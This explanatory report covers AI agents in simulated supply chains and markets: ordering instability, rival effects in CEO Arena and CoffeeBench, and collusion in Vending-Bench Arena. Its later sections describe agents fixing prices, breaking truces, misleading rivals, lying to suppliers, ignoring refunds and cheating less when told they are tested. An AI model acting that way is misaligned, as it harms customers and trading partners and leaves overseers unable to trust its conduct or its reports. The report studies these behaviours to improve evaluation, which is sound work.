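Deliveries can also run late because buyers order too much. Suppose a shop that usually sells 4 crates a week suddenly sells 8. It orders 8 to replace them and a few more in case demand keeps rising. The wholesaler sees a larger jump than the shop did, adds its own safety margin when it orders, and may run out of stock. The shop, still waiting for its goods, then orders again. Small swings in customer demand can grow this way into large swings in orders further up the supply chain, which is called the bullwhip effect. One cause is that buyers don't fully count the goods they have ordered but not yet received.

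Business schools teach the effect with the Beer Game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The players pay for unsold stock and for orders they can't fill, and together they try to keep the total cost low.

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) gave all four roles to AI agents and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Without special help, agents built on GPT-5 mini had costs 33% below the students', and agents built on Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% below. With a spending limit and better information, the best setup had costs 80% below the students'.

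Costs varied widely between runs of the same model. In 30 identical 25-week games, GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst game cost 8,644. The standard deviation was 26% of the average for Qwen-3 4B, 45% for GPT-5 mini and 52% for Llama 4 Maverick.

Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences "agent bullwhip". The retailer's orders in a given week varied little from run to run, but the factory's varied a lot, and the variation increased over the weeks. The effect persisted when customers bought exactly 4 units every week, so changing demand can't have been the only cause.

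Long and colleagues asked the model for 10 and then 100 answers per order and took the most common one, but neither number helped. This should have removed the variation if it came only from chance in the model's wording. A spending limit on each agent cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen-3 4B.

Training worked better for Qwen-3 4B. Long and colleagues had it play many games with random demand and reinforced decisions that led to lower costs. Its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the cost of its worst game fell from 2,847 to 1,353. These are small or older models, so the results are better evidence of what causes instability than of how a current leading model would order.

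### Too much preparation for a typhoon

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tests four more recent models in a similar supply chain. An importer buys from an overseas factory through a port and sells to a wholesaler, which sells to a retailer. The same model runs all four companies as separate agents. On day 11, the agents learn that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port from day 17 to day 19. On day 15, the forecast rises to 70% or falls to 30%. Orders take four days to arrive, so after the first warning, only those the importer places on days 11 and 12 can arrive before the possible closure.

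Average demand is 4 units a day, so a three-day port closure cuts off 12 units. With a 50% chance of closure, the expected shortage is 6 units. Joo and colleagues tested reference policies that prepare for different fractions of this shortage. In the best one, the importer alone stocked up for half of it, which cut the average cost by only about 1% over 1,000 simulated demand histories. When the importer prepared for the full shortage, the average cost barely changed, and larger reserves raised it. Costs also rose when all four companies prepared for the full shortage, because the retailer and wholesaler drew stock away from the importer before the port closed.

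The agents faced ten of the same demand histories, with and without the warnings. The table gives the extra units that all four companies ordered between days 11 and 15 when the forecast rose to 70%.

| Who places the orders | Extra units ordered | Average change in cost from the warnings | Cost with no typhoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, half the expected shortage | 7.0 | −7.8 | 593 |
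| Reference policy, full expected shortage | 14.0 | −2.0 | 593 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | +17.0 | 618 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | +26.3 | 686 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | +61.9 | 852 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | +169.4 | 1,051 |

Three of the four models ordered far more than the expected shortage justified, and none gained from the warnings on average, even when the port did close. The cost increase was statistically clear only for the two Claude models, whose costs rose in all ten histories. The smaller increases for the two GPT models could be due to chance, given so few histories.

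The Claude agents also spent heavily on extra stock when there was no disruption. When a port closed without warning, this added only 15 to the cost of the Opus chain, compared with 55 for the reference policy, because Opus already held so much stock. But holding that stock cost about 258 more over the 40 days and saved only 40 when the port closed.

Sonnet ordered less extra stock than Opus during the warning but lost much more, mainly because it kept placing extra orders while the port was closed and its wholesaler drained the importer's stock. In the runs where the forecast rose and the port then closed, the warnings tripled the importer's unfilled orders. Sonnet's importer gave goods on the way only about a quarter of the weight it gave stock on hand, and its retailer and factory tended to order more when more was on the way.

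The bullwhip effect was mostly absent in this experiment. In normal weather, every company's orders varied less than customer demand, whichever model placed them. The agents knew the range of customer demand in advance, which may have kept them from overreacting to a few busy days.

Language models can also underreact to warnings. Joo and colleagues cite a study in which models that read hurricane forecasts often set a port's alert level too low. They suggest that ordering daily may encourage over-ordering, because each day under a warning prompts another precaution. They tested the models only at low reasoning effort and with one version of the instructions, so more reasoning or different wording might change the result.

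Joo and colleagues propose testing whether it helps to show each agent the total of its stock and outstanding orders, so that it doesn't have to add them up itself. When Long and colleagues gave their agents such information, it helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

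## How can an agent's own performance be separated from its rivals' behaviour?

CEO Arena's rule-based reference policy gained between $50,000 and $104,000 in each of six markets against other simple programs. In 24 markets against AI agents, it lost $47,000 on average, even though each firm had more potential customers. The policy followed the same plan throughout, so most of the difference is probably due to its rivals.

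An agent's profit in a shared market reflects its rivals' decisions as well as its own. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation in games where players can gain or lose together, states that evaluators can measure an agent's performance in such games only relative to a population of other agents. Yan and colleagues try to separate an agent's effect on its profit from its rivals' effect by rerunning a market with one agent replaced. Other evaluators keep the rivals fixed or measure the market as a whole.

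### Why one seller's sales depend on the others

Each simulated customer in CEO Arena chooses among all the products on offer or buys nothing. Every option has an appeal, v. A product's appeal depends on its price, quality, service and advertising, and on how well it suits the customer. The chance that a customer chooses product i is

P(i) = exp(v_i) / [exp(v_0) + exp(v_1) + … + exp(v_n)],

where v_0 is the appeal of not buying and exp(v) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power v. The denominator includes every option, so a change in any product's appeal changes the sales of all the others.

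Suppose a seller has one rival, and customers find the two products and buying nothing equally attractive, so each option gets 33% of customers. If the rival's appeal rises by one unit, the rival's share rises to e / (e + 2), or 58%. The seller has changed nothing, but its share falls to 1 / (e + 2), or 21%, so it loses more than a third of its sales. The share of customers who buy nothing also falls to 21%, so half of the rival's new customers would otherwise have bought nothing.

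In CEO Arena, cutting the price of a $75 product by about $18 raises its appeal to the largest customer group by one unit. The seller pays $48 for the product, so the cut reduces its profit per sale from $27 to about $9. In the example above, the cut would lower profit per 100 customers from $900 to about $510 for the rival and about $570 for the seller that kept its price. The rival's mistake also makes a competent seller look worse. Some mistakes help other sellers instead. When a firm runs out of stock, about three-quarters of the customers it cannot serve choose again from the remaining offers.

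### Replacing one agent at a time

Yan and colleagues call their method matched replacement. It starts from a reference market of eight firms, each run by an agent built on a different model. All the firms begin with the same cash and stock. A firm's score is its final cash plus the liquidation value of its stock, minus the $516,000 it was worth at the start. To measure the effect of GPT-6 Astra, for example, they take these steps:

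1. They run the reference market for 500 days and record all eight scores.
2. They return to the first day with the same seed and put the rule-based firm in Astra's seat. The other seven agents keep their seats.
3. They run the new market for 500 days. The seven agents make fresh decisions and adapt to the market they now face.
4. They subtract each score in the replacement market from the corresponding score in the reference market.

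The seat should stay the same because some random events are tied to it. With eight agents to replace and three seeds, the method takes 24 replacement runs and three reference runs.

The private gain is the agent's score minus the score of the rule-based firm in the same seat. The externality on a rival is the rival's score with the agent in the market minus its score with the rule-based firm there instead. The market change is the difference between the two markets' total scores, so

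market change = private gain + sum of the seven externalities.

Astra's private gain was $116,000, and its seven rivals together did $350,000 better than they did with the rule-based firm, so the market change was about $467,000. GPT-5.6 Sol had a larger private gain of $132,000, but its rivals did $221,000 worse, for a market change of about −$90,000. An ordinary leaderboard would show both as successful companies but would not show their opposite effects on rivals.

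Astra's positive market change means that the market lost less money with Astra than with the rule-based firm in its seat. The published differences imply that the eight firms lost a combined $989,000 in the average reference market with Astra, compared with $1,456,000 with the rule-based firm. No reference market made an overall profit.

### The rankings

The table gives amounts in thousands of dollars, averaged over the three seeds. Each average score covers all 24 markets in which the firm appeared.

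| Firm run by | Average score | Private gain | Total effect on rivals | Market change | Bankruptcies in 24 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 117 | 116 | 350 | 467 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98 | 132 | −221 | −90 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8 | 23 | 134 | 157 | 0 |
| Rule-based program | −47 | – | – | – | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | 14 | −98 | −84 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | −53 | 109 | 56 | 0 |
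| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | −55 | −518 | −573 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | −327 | −131 | −458 | 3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | −460 | −180 | −640 | 9 |

The rule-based program came fourth, ahead of five of the eight AI agents. Several of these models now have stronger successors, so the ranking is weak evidence about the best agents available today.

In the three reference markets, Astra made about $63,000 on average, while the rule-based firm in its seat lost about $53,000. The difference, $116,000, is Astra's private gain. It almost equals Astra's average score, but this is a coincidence.

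DeepSeek V4 Flash has an average score well below the rule-based program's, but its private gain is positive. In the reference markets it lost about $55,000, less than the $69,000 that the rule-based program lost in the same seat. It did about $220,000 worse when the rule-based program replaced Astra and about $179,000 worse when the program replaced Sol. Those markets pull down its average, so its ranking depends partly on which rivals it faced.

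Other losses had little to do with rivals. On day 105 of one run, a Doubao agent raised its stock targets for two products to 10,000 units each. The company spent $469,000 on stock the next day, which left it with $57, and it went bankrupt on day 110.

### Why Astra's rivals did better

Astra's rivals gained because their spending fell by more than their revenue. Their combined revenue was $437,000 lower on average than with the rule-based firm in the market, and their spending was $793,000 lower. Sol's rivals lost $1,066,000 in revenue, which was more than the $882,000 they saved in spending. Sol also took more of the available customers than Astra did. It had 13,000 to 16,000 more consumer orders than the rule-based firm, while Astra had 6,000 to 7,000 more.

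Many of these agents were spending more than their sales justified, so spending less could raise their scores even as they lost customers. Yan and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, since their experiment doesn't show that Astra caused them to spend less. The pattern also varied, and on one seed Astra's rivals had both higher revenue and higher spending.

A positive market change isn't necessarily good for customers, because the scores measure only firms' gains and losses. If a new agent started a price war, the market change could be negative even though customers paid less.

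### How stable are these effects?

Yan and colleagues ran the reference market and all eight replacements twice more on one of the seeds. The ranking by operating result was fairly stable across the three sets of runs. Astra came first in all three, Sol came second or third, and the rule-based program came third or fourth. Qwen averaged a loss of $20,000, then a profit of $26,000, then a loss of $52,000, so its small overall profit could easily be luck.

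The effects on rivals were less consistent. Across the three sets on that seed, Astra's total effect on its rivals was $366,000, −$168,000 and $313,000. Because the seed was the same, the change of sign came from the agents' own variation. Sol's effect on that seed was steady, at −$333,000, −$347,000 and −$320,000, but on another seed it was $197,000. The difference between the two agents is better supported than either estimate alone, because Astra's effect was higher than Sol's in all five comparisons.

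The evidence about particular pairs of agents is much weaker. Eight agents form 56 directed pairs, since Astra's effect on Sol can differ from Sol's effect on Astra. Yan and colleagues singled out a pair as relatively stable if its average effect over the five comparisons was larger than the standard deviation. Only four pairs qualified:

- Astra raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by an average of $170,000.
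- Astra raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by $104,000.
- Sol lowered Claude Sonnet 5's score by $135,000.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro lowered Doubao's score by $91,000.

Even these four pairs may be due to chance. If no agent affected any other, and the five comparisons were independent and normally distributed, about 9% of pairs, or five of the 56, would still pass this test. The comparisons are not fully independent, so this estimate is rough, but finding four is no evidence that any particular pair has a real effect.

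An agent's measured externality also depends on which firm replaces it in the comparison. On the repeated seed, Yan and colleagues also used an inactive replacement, which kept its initial prices and stock targets and spent nothing on advertising or development. Astra's rivals did $170,000 better with Astra than with the rule-based firm but $152,000 worse than with the inactive one, so whether Astra helps its rivals depends on the replacement. Sol's rivals did worse with Sol than with either replacement, by $333,000 and $354,000 respectively.

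The market change had the same sign with a different replacement for seven of the eight agents, which Yan and colleagues take as support for the overall pattern. The effects on individual rivals kept their sign in only 33 of 56 pairs, not much more than the 28 expected by chance. Each agent also had only one run against the inactive firm.

Matched replacement can reliably measure the difference made by having this agent, instead of this program, in this seat among these seven rivals. It doesn't measure how the agent would perform among other rivals or identify what caused the difference. After the first few weeks, all seven rivals are responding to one another as well as to the replacement, so the method cannot isolate one agent's direct influence on another.

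### Keeping the rivals fixed

An evaluator can also give every tested agent the same opponents. In *FM-Bench* (2026), 15 models each run a football club for 20 simulated years against scripted opponents of graded strength. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), which covers ten strategy board games, tests three conventional game-playing programs in the same seats, against the same AI opponents and with the same seeds. This resembles matched replacement, but it is meant to show how strong the programs are relative to the AI players.

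*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) uses opponents that can adapt. Two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers bargain and trade for 90 days. The tested model runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. The same model always runs those five firms, but their behaviour still depends on what the tested roaster does.

Each of the eight tested models had three runs. The table shows average net income, in thousands of dollars, for five of these models and two simple programs.

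| Tested roaster run by | Tested roaster | Rival roaster | Both farmers | Both retailers | All six firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.9 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 22.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.4 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 26.0 | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6 | −0.4 | 10.4 | 35.8 | 51.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.6 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 22.5 | 35.1 |
| Rule-based program | 3.2 | 10.3 | 4.5 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.2 | −1.0 | 8.8 | 21.9 | 29.5 |
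| Program that does nothing | −2.8 | 15.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 14.6 |

The rival roaster's results show how much a score can depend on competition. The same model ran the rival with the same settings every time, yet it earned $15,700 when the tested roaster did nothing and lost $1,000 against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini also lost money, so an agent that performs poorly can still be hard to compete against.

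Sonnet 5.5 and Astra are clearly ahead of the other models, but the gap between the two is smaller than the $3,500 standard deviation in Sonnet's results. Sonnet offered farmers an average of 15% less than their asking prices for unroasted coffee, while the other models, including Astra, offered 2% to 9% less. Sonnet paid about $4 a kilogram and the others paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues conclude that Sonnet's lead was largely money transferred from the farmers.

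Yan and colleagues' subtraction can be applied roughly here, with the rule-based roaster as the replacement. Sonnet's private gain is $12,700, and the other five firms lose a net $3,500 between them. Astra's private gain is $11,200, and the others gain about $8,300. Most of the damage from Sonnet falls on the rival roaster, which earns $8,100 less, while the farmers lose only $1,400. The transfer from farmers is larger when Sonnet is compared with other AI models, because most of them paid the farmers more than the rule-based program did.

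To test whether the results depend on which model runs the other firms, Sugiura and colleagues ran five models for 30 days with a weaker model, Qwen3.8-Flash, in that role. Sonnet's income rose from $4,324 to $7,920 and Astra's from $3,046 to $7,437, while Kimi K3.1 Pro's barely changed, from $740 to $783. The five models kept the same order, which makes it less likely that Sonnet led merely because it had been trading with copies of itself.

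*SocialGym* (2026), which rates models on games of social skill, likewise found that a model's rating depended little on which opponents it faced. Rankings may therefore stay the same against different rivals even when the amounts of money change. The role matters more in CoffeeBench, where Claude Opus 5.5 did best as a farmer and Astra did best as a retailer.

CoffeeBench is well suited to comparing models for one job in one kind of market. A model's net income alone doesn't show whether the model created value or took it from its suppliers, so the incomes of the other five firms are useful too. The design can't predict results against untested types of rival.

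### Measuring the whole market

*Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) puts all the tested models in one market, as Vending-Bench Arena does, and also measures how unequal that market becomes. Twenty models run competing retailers, each starting with 22,500 in cash. At every step the retailers bid for a limited supply of goods, then set prices and write a slogan. A retailer's slogan affects which customers notice it, and each customer buys from the cheapest retailer they have noticed that still has stock.

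The auction creates a rivalry that CEO Arena lacks, because every item one retailer wins is unavailable to the rest. Retailers that could meet more of their customers' demand tended to earn more profit, with a rank correlation of 0.88. One model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, never made a valid bid, so it earned nothing and left more stock for the other 19.

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged a profit of 36,589 over ten runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 26,104. Together they made just over half of all profit. Most of the other models made less than 4,000. The models date mainly from 2024 and 2025, so these figures are more useful for showing how the market behaves than for choosing an agent.

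Zheng and colleagues measure wealth inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all firms have the same amount and approaches 1 if one firm has everything. It rose from 0.07 to 0.21, and the share of the four largest firms rose from 23% to 33%. The sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.05 for 20 equal firms and 1 for a monopoly, stayed between about 0.08 and 0.10. A sum that high is hard to reconcile with four firms holding only 23%, so the two measures may be based on different quantities, such as sales and wealth.

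Zheng and colleagues describe the result as "winner-take-most". That term describes the profits better than the market, which remained far from a monopoly, with firms still changing rank. But only about 40% of the retailers were still active by the end. A run lasts only six steps, too few to tell whether the leaders would eventually drive out the rest or lose their advantage.

Unlike an agent's profit or private gain, these measures can show whether a group of agents produces a few large winners or many similar firms, but not which agent is responsible. Gemini 2.5 Pro might have increased inequality by outbidding everyone, or inequality might have risen just as much without it because so many of the other models bid badly. Running the same market with a simple bidding program in Gemini's place would help distinguish these explanations.

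## Do competing agents collude, deceive or destabilise markets?

Sellers that can write to each other can agree to keep prices high, and any of them can then break the agreement. Vending-Bench Arena, the multi-agent version of Andon Labs' vending simulation, allows both. In July 2026, agents built on Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six of their games. Two months later, agents built on Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, according to Andon Labs.

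### How the Arena works

Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location as its rivals for a simulated year and is scored on its own final bank balance. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that the agents can email each other, trade goods and transfer money. They know their rivals are AI models but not which ones, because each agent goes by a human name. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so a small difference in price can decide who makes the sale.

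Andon Labs tells each agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance. When it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it also told agents that "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating" and that it would shut down the others, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for that model. Agents can complain to management, but in the July round management answered every message with the same automatic reply and never intervened, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

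### Why sellers undercut a price floor

In July, when the agents were all paying $1.50 for a bottle, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor, an agreement that no seller would charge less than $2.15. TechCrunch reported this on July 29, in an article that Reece (2026) summarises.

The table shows daily profits for two sellers with these costs and prices. It uses an invented demand rule in which customers buy 100 bottles a day from the cheaper seller, or 50 from each if the prices are equal.

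| | Seller B charges $2.15 | Seller B charges $2.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A charges $2.15 | A earns $32.50, B earns $32.50 | A earns $0, B earns $64.00 |
| Seller A charges $2.14 | A earns $64.00, B earns $0 | A earns $32.00, B earns $32.00 |

If B keeps to the floor, A nearly doubles its profit by charging a cent less. If B has cut its price, A has to match the cut to sell half the bottles. So on any single day, A earns more at $2.14 whatever B does, and the same is true for B.

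Over a longer period, the result depends on how B responds. If B matches the cut and both stay at $2.14, each earns 50 cents a day less than under the agreement, so it would take 63 days for A to lose the $31.50 it gained on the first day. If B instead drops to $1.51 for good and A has to follow, each earns 50 cents a day, which doesn't cover the $2 daily fee. A then earns $64.50 over the first two days, compared with $65 under the agreement, and falls further behind every day after that.

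The threat of a lasting price war can hold an agreement together. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 made such a threat when it told a rival to restore its prices and warned that the rival would run out of money first. These threats deter less near the end of the year, when a rival has little future profit left to lose.

### February: one agent organises the others

In the February 2026 round, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 persuaded all three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models. After they agreed, it congratulated itself on its successful "pricing coordination".

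Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 also deceived its rivals, deliberately sending them to expensive suppliers and denying it several simulated months later. It sold chocolate bars at a high markup to competitors that badly needed stock. That markup is ruthless but ordinary business, whereas giving a rival false advice and then lying about it is dishonest in any market.

In Vending-Bench, Opus 4.6 told a supplier by email that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. It had also been buying from others, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. The lie brought the supplier's prices down by 40%, a large gain in a business where purchase prices matter so much.

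### July: the seller that proposed the floor broke it first

In July, Sol promised the other agents that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. As soon as they agreed to the $2.15 price floor, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) retells TechCrunch's account of what followed. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day it accused Sol of manipulation, but wrote that it wouldn't report Sol to management because the price cut was competitive, not fraudulent. Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, and Sol asked management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement that Sol had broken first.

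Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic. Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later made similar proposals, including one to divide the products among the sellers so that they wouldn't compete.

The truce counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many agreements each agent made. An agent that joins twenty and breaks ten is more involved in collusion than one that joins two and breaks both, but it breaks a smaller share of its agreements. Breaking a price agreement also helps customers by lowering prices. Sol's conduct was still dishonest, because it seems to have proposed the price floor in order to undercut it.

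According to TechFeed, Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. That claim and the Arena results can both be true, because an average over many kinds of test may be a poor guide to how a model behaves when it has rivals, a profit target and no effective supervision.

### Opus 5 did not earn $11,182 in the Arena

Andon Labs' solo Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard lists Opus 5 at $11,181.87, averaged over five runs. TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both wrongly give this figure, rounded to $11,182, as Opus 5's average balance in the July contest.

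Sol finished first in the Arena with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. An error in TechRepublic's article makes the agent that broke the most agreements look like the winner, although the same article also reports that Sol won.

Sol's lead of about $400 is small compared with the $2,094 margin of error on Opus 5's solo average. If the Arena results vary nearly as much, six games are too few to show which of the two is the better competitor.

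### Collusion varies from model to model

Andon Labs has run several other rounds, and the models differ considerably.

| Arena round, 2026 | Agents | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 initiated them, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 refused |
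| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined them in all six games; all three models broke truces |
| September | GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 | None |

Andon Labs acknowledges in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that the June round had only five runs. It also compared the two Claude models in its other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collude.

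Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude. The share of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice as large, so it sent more than twelve times as many coordination emails.

Collusion didn't reliably lead to a high score. Fable 5 finished last in June, behind a model that accepted its proposals and one that refused them. In the July Arena, Opus 5 earned about 37% less than it did alone, and Sol earned 23% less. In September, when nobody colluded, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 (27% less than it did alone), Opus 5.5 $8,094 (12% less) and Grok 4.7 $7,930 (25% less). The opponents changed between rounds, so these figures don't measure the effect of collusion, but nothing in them suggests that it protected the agents' profits.

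The September agents didn't collude, but all three models deceived suppliers, which a test for collusion alone would have missed. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as the prices its previous distributor had charged. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy into its notes of hiding duplicate shipments.

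### Do agents do what they write?

Emails are easy to search for evidence of collusion, but counting suspicious messages can overstate the harm, because an agreement affects customers only if the sellers act on it. Colosseum, a framework for testing whether AI agents collude, found that agents sometimes plan in text to collude and then don't act on the plan.

The agents in Andon Labs' simulations have sometimes acted on their plans. In one run, Opus 4.8 agreed to a rival's proposal, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and later noted that the other two parties were keeping to the deal. These price increases are much stronger evidence of collusion than the agents' emails.

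Agents could also keep prices high without exchanging a message, if each learned that cutting its price would provoke the others. A search of the emails would miss this. An evaluator could test for it by running the same game with email, without email, and in a third version where sellers can't see each other's prices. If prices were higher with email, the messages probably helped the sellers to coordinate. If prices stayed high without email and fell only when sellers couldn't see each other's prices, the agents were probably coordinating without messages.

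### Were the agents just following instructions?

The most obvious objection to these findings is that Andon Labs asked for this behaviour by telling the agents to do whatever it takes and, in at least one round, threatening to shut down the losers. An agent that bluffs in a vending-machine game may be no more dishonest than a person who bluffs at poker.

The instructions probably encourage misconduct, but they can't explain the differences between models in the same game. In June, Fable 5 proposed price agreements to GPT-5.5, which refused them and finished ahead. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and in September it had the highest solo score of any model. A model can clearly try to maximise profit honestly.

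The comparison with poker also has a weakness, because poker players have agreed to a game that allows bluffing, whereas nobody told these agents that lying to suppliers or fixing prices was allowed. Some of the agents described such conduct as wrong. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it under the name of "market stabilization". A business owner who tells an agent to maximise profit could easily forget to tell it to obey competition law.

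The Manager Coercion Benchmark tests how AI models treat other AI models that they manage. According to TechRepublic, explicitly forbidding coercion reduced the most extreme behaviour in all the models tested. This suggests that instructions matter, though an agent managing a subordinate doesn't face the same temptation as a seller with two rivals. An equivalent test in the Arena would run the same models and seeds with three sets of instructions: the current one, one without the shutdown threat, and one that explicitly forbids lying and price-fixing. If agents still colluded under the third set, their collusion couldn't be attributed to the prompt.

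### What if the agents know it is a simulation?

An agent may see no harm in cheating customers it believes are imaginary. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If this is why agents cheat, they would treat real people better than they treat customers in the Arena.

Awareness of being tested can also make agents behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes wondered what punishments the designers might have programmed, and it turned down one agreement as risky and probably against the rules. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. The two refusals look the same in the final results, but one based on fear of punishment gives less reason to expect good conduct when the agent thinks nobody is watching.

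A small experiment outside any market suggests that at least one recent model cheats less when told it is being tested. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. One version of the instructions began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding that line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly moved, from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

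Recognising a test could therefore bias the results in either direction, and the direction may differ between models. The Arena's reports of misconduct show what agents can do under these conditions, but they are poor estimates of how often the same agents would misbehave in a real shop. A clean record from a model like Fable 5.2 is also weak evidence that it would stay honest outside a test.

### Price collapses and false identities

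Agents can damage a market without agreeing on anything. Agent Bazaar, a simulated marketplace, covers two ways this can happen. In one, prices collapse. In the other, a single agent floods the market by posing as many different sellers.

The payoff table above shows how a collapse can start. Each cut makes sense for the seller making it, but 64 cuts of one cent take the price from $2.15 to $1.51, where neither seller can pay its daily fee. Customers benefit at first, but if the sellers then go bankrupt, customers may be left with empty machines, or with one surviving seller that can charge what it likes. This could happen very quickly if AI agents check each other's prices every few minutes and none considers where the cuts will end.

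The second scenario is called a Sybil attack. In an invented example, a market has ten honest sellers and one cheat, and buyers choose at random. A buyer meets the cheat about 9% of the time. If the cheat uses 20 accounts instead of one, 20 of the 30 sellers are fraudulent and the risk rises to 67%. Banning one account reduces it only to 66%. The attack takes little effort for an AI agent, which can write 20 different product descriptions and answer customers under 20 names at once.

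Financial trouble may lead to further misconduct. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents, many of which went bankrupt after ordinary coordination failures. It found that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses, and that the available ways to recover them are often harmful, such as dealing on the dark web. If so, an evaluation that includes only healthy businesses could miss some of the worst behaviour.

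### Scoring conduct as well as profit

Scoring agents by their final balance can reward misconduct. Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54 over the six July games, while Sol refunded $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty, which was true under the scoring rules.

Subtracting unpaid refunds from the balance as debts would hardly change the ranking. If Opus 5 owed about as much as Sol paid, its debt would be roughly $108 a game, or 1.5% of its balance. A buyer who looked only at the corrected score would still not know that the agent ignored nearly every complaint.

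Fines have a similar weakness, because misconduct may still be profitable after paying them. If colluding earns an agent an extra $1,000 and the simulator catches it one time in five, the fine must exceed $5,000 to make collusion unprofitable on average. Even a heavy fine deters only an agent that takes it into account, and the DeepSeek agent in Business Arena ignored fines and kept trading without a permit.

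It is better to report conduct separately from profit, and as a rate. An evaluator could record how often an agent proposed a price agreement, how often it accepted one when invited, and how long it kept to the terms. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals in four games are good evidence of restraint because it clearly had the opportunity to collude. An agent that never emails its rivals would also form no cartels, but evaluators would not learn how it responds to that opportunity. The report should also include the prices customers paid and the effects on rivals and suppliers, since an agent can follow every rule and still do harm.

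Lies are harder to count. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This avoids counting errors caused by missing information as lies. But the same false price can count as a lie for one agent and an honest mistake for another whose harness has already deleted the true price. The second part of the rule works only when the model writes down its reasoning. An evaluator could reduce both problems by putting the true price in every agent's context window just before it negotiates, so that any agent that gives a false quote had the correct figure available.

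## How well do agents choose among other agents' services?

An agent that hires another agent can see what the other offers to do, but usually not how often it gets the job right. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), for example, each agent publishes a card that lists its skills, how to send it a request, and what form the answer will take. The card has no field for accuracy, so a reliable agent and an unreliable one can publish identical cards.

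*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") but buyers don't, so buyers pay only what an average car is worth and owners of good cars stop selling.

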